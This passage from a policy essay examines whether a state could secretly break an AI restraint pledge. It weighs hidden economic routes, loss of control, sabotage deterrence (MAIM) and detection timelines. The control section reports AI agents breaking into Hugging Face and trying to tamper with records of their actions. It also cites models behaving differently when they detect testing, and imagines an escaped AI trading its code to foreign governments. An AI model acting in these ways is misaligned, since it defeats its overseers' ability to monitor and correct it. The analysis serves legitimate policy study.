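|---|---|---|
| −0.14 (rivals copy some of it) | 1.6 times as good | 3.4 times as good |
| 0 (no copying and no self-improvement) | 1.6 times as good | 4.5 times as good |
| 0.5 (strong self-improvement) | 1.9 times as good | 32 times as good |

The middle row probably fits a well-kept secret better than the top one does, since rivals can't easily copy something they have never seen. A state that sells and publishes nothing doesn't need a special effort to stop its technology from spreading through trade, which is the problem that worries Davidson most. But secrecy also keeps the technology out of the factories and offices where it would make the country richer.

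The economic routes differ in how much they would reveal:

| Route | What the cheating state must do | What its rival might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving research | Run the secret model on AI research | Very little, if the work takes place in known data centres |
| Deployment flywheel | Let many companies use the model and learn from the results | New products and unusually productive companies |
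| Hardware reinvestment | Earn more and spend it on chips and power | Faster growth, large chip orders and new data centres |
| Accelerating growth of the whole economy | Use robots to build factories and more robots | Mines, factories and rising electricity use |
| Taking resources in space | Launch large amounts of equipment | Rocket launches and activity in orbit |

While the lead is hidden, it therefore depends mainly on self-improving research. If the research doesn't improve itself, the cheating state can still accumulate useful, better technology, but its lead won't accelerate and its economy won't grow much faster.

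The cheating state could use some of its model's inventions without revealing the model. It might ask the model to design a better battery, chip or drug, then credit the design to an ordinary laboratory. Both the United States and China have companies large enough to make a few such successes look normal. These inventions would bring in some income, which the state could spend on hardware. But a few profitable inventions would not make a large economy grow several times faster, and hundreds of breakthroughs from one country in a year would make its rival suspicious.

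To gain most of the economic benefit, the cheating state would eventually have to use its AI openly. In Sytsma's simulations, where the leader can deploy the technology openly from the start, a 100-fold income gap takes about ten years on average to develop, even when the technology is self-improving. A state that had hidden its lead for several years might need less time because it would start further ahead. But the complying state could restart its own programme, restrict trade and look for allies as soon as it noticed the change. The simulated follower usually responds when the income gap reaches 5-fold, and a gap that large would be obvious from trade figures and satellite images without anyone having to find the secret model.

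The open phase could be much shorter if the hidden research had already produced designs for robots that quickly build more robots. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive capital, such as factories, machines and infrastructure, at about $400 trillion. If the cheating state owned a fifth of it, two doublings would bring it level with everyone else combined, assuming the others added nothing. Davidson estimates that capital could double about once a year soon after AGI, so this would take about two years. With monthly doubling it would take two months, and trade restrictions might come too late. He doubts that capital would double monthly so soon after AGI but thinks faster doubling is more plausible after a software intelligence explosion. The economic danger from a hidden lead therefore depends on how much of the work the state can finish in secret. It can design a robot factory on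 a computer, but it has to find materials, build the first few factories and test them in the real world.

Once the secret was out, the contest would depend on whether the United States or China had cheated. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so its economy would have to triple relative to the rest of the world to reach half. Together with its allies it already produces more than half, but it would have deceived them too, and they might not want to join a bloc whose leader was on its way to dominating them. China produces less than a fifth of world output at market exchange rates and would have to grow about fivefold relative to everyone else, but it has more factories to convert and would need less foreign help to build robots. The United States would probably have to let other countries make much of the equipment, which would give them the technology and some of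 the income from it.

A pledge also has economic costs when both sides keep it. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a future in which AI works autonomously with one in which it only assists people. Giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as greater safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP. The complying state bears this economic loss whether or not its rival cheats. Cheating adds to it mainly once the rival starts using its secret AI on a large scale.

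## Whether the leader could control and use the lead before rivals respond

Even if a state hides its project, pulls ahead and finds ways to turn better AI into power, it still has to control its AI and finish before its rival can stop it. Developing AI fast enough to get far ahead also makes the AI harder to control.

### Losing control of the leading system

The strongest AI gives a decisive strategic advantage only to whoever controls it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore doubt that an intelligence explosion would make even the state that started it dominant. The explosion would bring dangerous systems sooner and leave their makers less time to be careful.

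Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by asking what dominance requires. To overpower every rival, an AI would have to beat their AI as well as their armies. If it improved gradually, rivals would keep up or see the danger in time to interfere, so a decisive lead probably requires very rapid improvement. Engineers would then have little time to replace control methods that had worked on weaker systems. Losing control would also be most dangerous in this case, because an AI that could defeat a rival superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its own government.

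The usual reply is that AI would speed up safety research as well. Better models give safety researchers more realistic systems to study, and can do some of the research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already beaten human experts at one safety research problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI can help, but expect a state in a race to use most of its AI to improve capabilities. OpenAI had a team working towards an automated safety researcher and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. It reportedly never provided that share, and it disbanded the team in 2024.

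Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as it could safely handle a more capable AI than any it has. Suppose that each step up in capability takes six months, and so does learning to handle each step safely. If AI then makes capability research ten times faster and safety research five times faster, after a year the developer has advanced 20 steps but can safely handle only 10. A careful developer would advance only 10 steps, which is still five times the old pace. With these invented numbers, the need for control halves the leader's speed, but its lead still grows, provided it is willing to wait.

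A cheating state whose rival has really stopped can wait longer than a state in an open race. But each extra month gives others another chance to discover the project, and secrecy keeps out outside experts who might notice a problem. The project's own staff might also miss problems. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they lose the expertise they need to find faults, and that an AI with the wrong goals could pass those goals on to its successors. Rendall and colleagues add that leading models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

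The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident shows that control of current systems can fail, but it is little evidence of how often control of a superintelligent system would fail. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 per cent or higher.

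An escaped AI might even end the secret lead by sending its own code and engineering instructions to foreign governments in return for their help, a suggestion that Rendall and colleagues attribute to Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk.

Control could also fail because the AI obeys the wrong people. The small group in charge of it, whether company executives or security officials, would be far more powerful than the rest of the state. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much more likely to succeed. They write about the United States, but Chinese leaders would also have reason to fear such a group.

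The risk of losing control of the AI is a reason to doubt that cheating would benefit a state, but it is little comfort to the complying state, because a state that cheats anyway endangers everyone. If the cheat loses control, no government gains a decisive strategic advantage, but the complying state could still lose its independence or its population to the AI.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Once the complying state suspects a violation, it can demand inspections, restart its own programme, look for allies, sabotage the secret project or threaten force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on sabotage and threats of force. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. In their theory, no state makes a bid for dominance through AI because each knows that its rivals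 would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

A rival might begin its sabotage by covertly interfering with a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The state under attack could back down at any stage. Hendrycks has proposed that the trigger for sabotage should be thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that nuclear deterrence has a much clearer trigger than deterrence by AI sabotage. Everyone can see a missile launch, but AI research becomes automated in small steps, and no single step seems worth a war. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that a state that waits until research is fully automated would be reacting very late. The essay also finds the proposal circular,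 because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a trigger can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. That example doesn't help much with a hidden lead, because the United States would notice a nationwide blackout immediately, while a rival could automate its research without any outward sign. A restraint pledge would help more, because it could define the forbidden work and provide for inspections before anyone had to make a threat.

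Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. MIRI says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. A developer that discovers interference in a training run can go back to a saved copy. In the war games that the essay's author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but never halted it, though he admits that the sample is small.

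In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a threat of sabotage gives a state little incentive to stop its AI project. The state loses the project whether it gives in or ignores the threat, so it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that slowing a project is worthwhile even if nothing can stop it. They note that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would take money and time away from research. A state that pays for this protection also reveals what it is planning. This is a good answer for a single giant, visible site, but a weaker one for a secret project spread over many small sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such projects to become more practical as algorithms improve, so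 they see this kind of deterrence as temporary.

The threat might also be too dangerous to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government considering sabotage of an American project would have to weigh possible domination later against possible nuclear war now. An American government would face a similar choice about a Chinese project. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the pursuit of superintelligence creates this danger, since frightened states will consider sabotage with or without their proposal. That is probably right, but it supports MAIM more as a prediction of what states will do than as a plan for keeping the peace.

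Two of the three RAND researchers who raised the problem with incentives would rather reduce the fear than threaten preventive war. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and they regard the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as dangerous in itself.

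### Why belief in dominance invites attack

Katzke and Futerman use that danger to argue against racing. People who want to race assume that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If both assumptions are true, a rival that sees a superintelligence project nearing completion will regard it as a threat to its own survival. The rival may then attack, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles to try to keep the war limited. Its reason to attack before the project is finished grows stronger the more decisive it expects the advantage to be.

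Better security doesn't solve the problem. If the rival can steal the project's results, the leader loses its lead. If the rival can't steal them, it has more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do.
- It misleads them about its progress.
- They think they are likely enough to win the race themselves.

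A pledge makes the first unlikely, since governments would hardly agree to restrain a technology they didn't see as important. The third requires a close race, and a complying state that discovers it is well behind won't think it is in one. A cheating state therefore has to rely on deception, which Katzke and Futerman consider very hard to sustain.

They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring dominance should also expect a rival to fight, but they don't claim that it would bring dominance. The rival might not fight, however. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. They think a state would be most likely to risk nuclear war if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Wildeford and Delaney add that governments see AI training as normal and missile strikes on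 data centres as outrageous. A pledge would also change that comparison, because the training would then break a promise.

### Acting on suspicion

Secrecy delays a response only until the other side becomes suspicious. After that, secrecy can make things worse, because a government that can't find out what its rival is doing has to act on a guess.

Suppose that a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. It then sees a warning sign, such as a number of leading researchers quietly leaving their jobs. It would see this sign 80 per cent of the time if the rival were cheating and 20 per cent of the time if not. The chance that the rival is cheating is now

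0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

So the rival is probably innocent. But suppose the government scores being dominated at −100 and the consequences of a limited attack at −20, and expects the attack to work. If it believes that cheating always leads to dominance, waiting has an expected score of −31, so it attacks. If it believes that a cheat has only a one-in-three chance of achieving dominance, the expected score of waiting is about −10, so it holds off. The evidence of cheating is the same in both cases, so a false alarm is more dangerous when the government believes that a lead would be decisive.

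Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a related accident, in which a state knows its rival is hiding its best work and fires missiles at the wrong data centre. Suspicion can also lead to less drastic responses. The complying state could put more submarines to sea, demand an inspection, or prepare to restart its research, and could reverse all of these if the suspicion proved false.

### The power to dominate and the decision to do it

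A state might cheat without wanting to dominate anyone. It might only fear that its rival is cheating, or want better medicines and a stronger economy. Countries also live peacefully beside neighbours that could conquer them. Canada, for example, doesn't plan to sabotage the American armed forces, though it could never defeat them.

Canada has long experience of how the United States behaves, but China and the United States have much less reason to trust each other. A government that has just discovered that its rival broke a pledge has even less reason to trust the rival's promises. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia would not be reassured if the United States said that superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. Katzke and Futerman think some American statements give China and Russia good reason to worry, and they quote Dario Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI to secure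 "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991".

Even a sincere assurance covers only the people who give it. The next president or general secretary would inherit the same power and might have other plans. If the advantage is permanent, the weaker state has to trust every future government of the stronger one and could not correct a mistake. A threatened government may therefore ignore its rival's assurances and respond to what the rival could do. The cheating state could reassure it by sharing the technology or accepting inspectors, but both would give away part of the lead.

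### Detection against irreversibility

The outcome may depend on which state finishes first. The leader has to complete its research and then build whatever makes its advantage irreversible, meaning that the complying state could do nothing to regain its independence. The complying state has to detect the project, decide what to do, and carry out an effective response.

The figures in this table are illustrative and in months. Detection time runs from the day the cheating state begins fully automated research. The 18 months of research are roughly Chan and colleagues' estimate for a tenfold acceleration.

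| Case | Leader's research | Leader's building | Detection | Decision | Response | Complying state's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spy or whistleblower reveals the research | 18 | 24 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| Building gives the project away after 3 months | 18 | 24 | 21 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| The same, but research takes 1 month | 1 | 24 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| The same as the second case, but the government hesitates | 18 | 24 | 21 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
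| The same as the second case, but building takes 6 months | 18 | 6 | 21 | 3 | 6 | −6 |

The margin is the leader's total minus the complying state's. In the last case the margin is negative, so the response comes six months too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to the MIRI essay a worry that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, and reply that most projections give months to years. The second and third cases still have the same margin, because the complying state notices nothing until building starts. If it finds out that way, the length of the research matters only if it changes the building time. Extremely fast research might well shorten the building time by producing better robots or a weapon that needs hardly any building.

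A cyberattack or a new way of finding mobile missile launchers could also need very little construction, so the last case may be more accurate for those routes. Missile defences or an economy larger than all the others combined may take more than 24 months to build. If the leader insists on checking that its AI is under control, it will need more time. A leader that learns it has been discovered may skip those checks, which would help it finish first but make it more likely to lose control of its AI.

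In the table, a response either works or fails, but sabotage would probably just delay the leader. Suppose that in the last case the complying state had authorised sabotage in advance. The sabotage begins as soon as the state detects the project, in month 21, and delays the leader by nine months. The leader then finishes in month 33, three months after the full response takes effect. If the government had spent three months deciding whether to allow the sabotage, the sabotage would have begun in month 24, just as the leader finished. Authorising it in advance is risky, though, because the government could then act on a false alarm without further debate.
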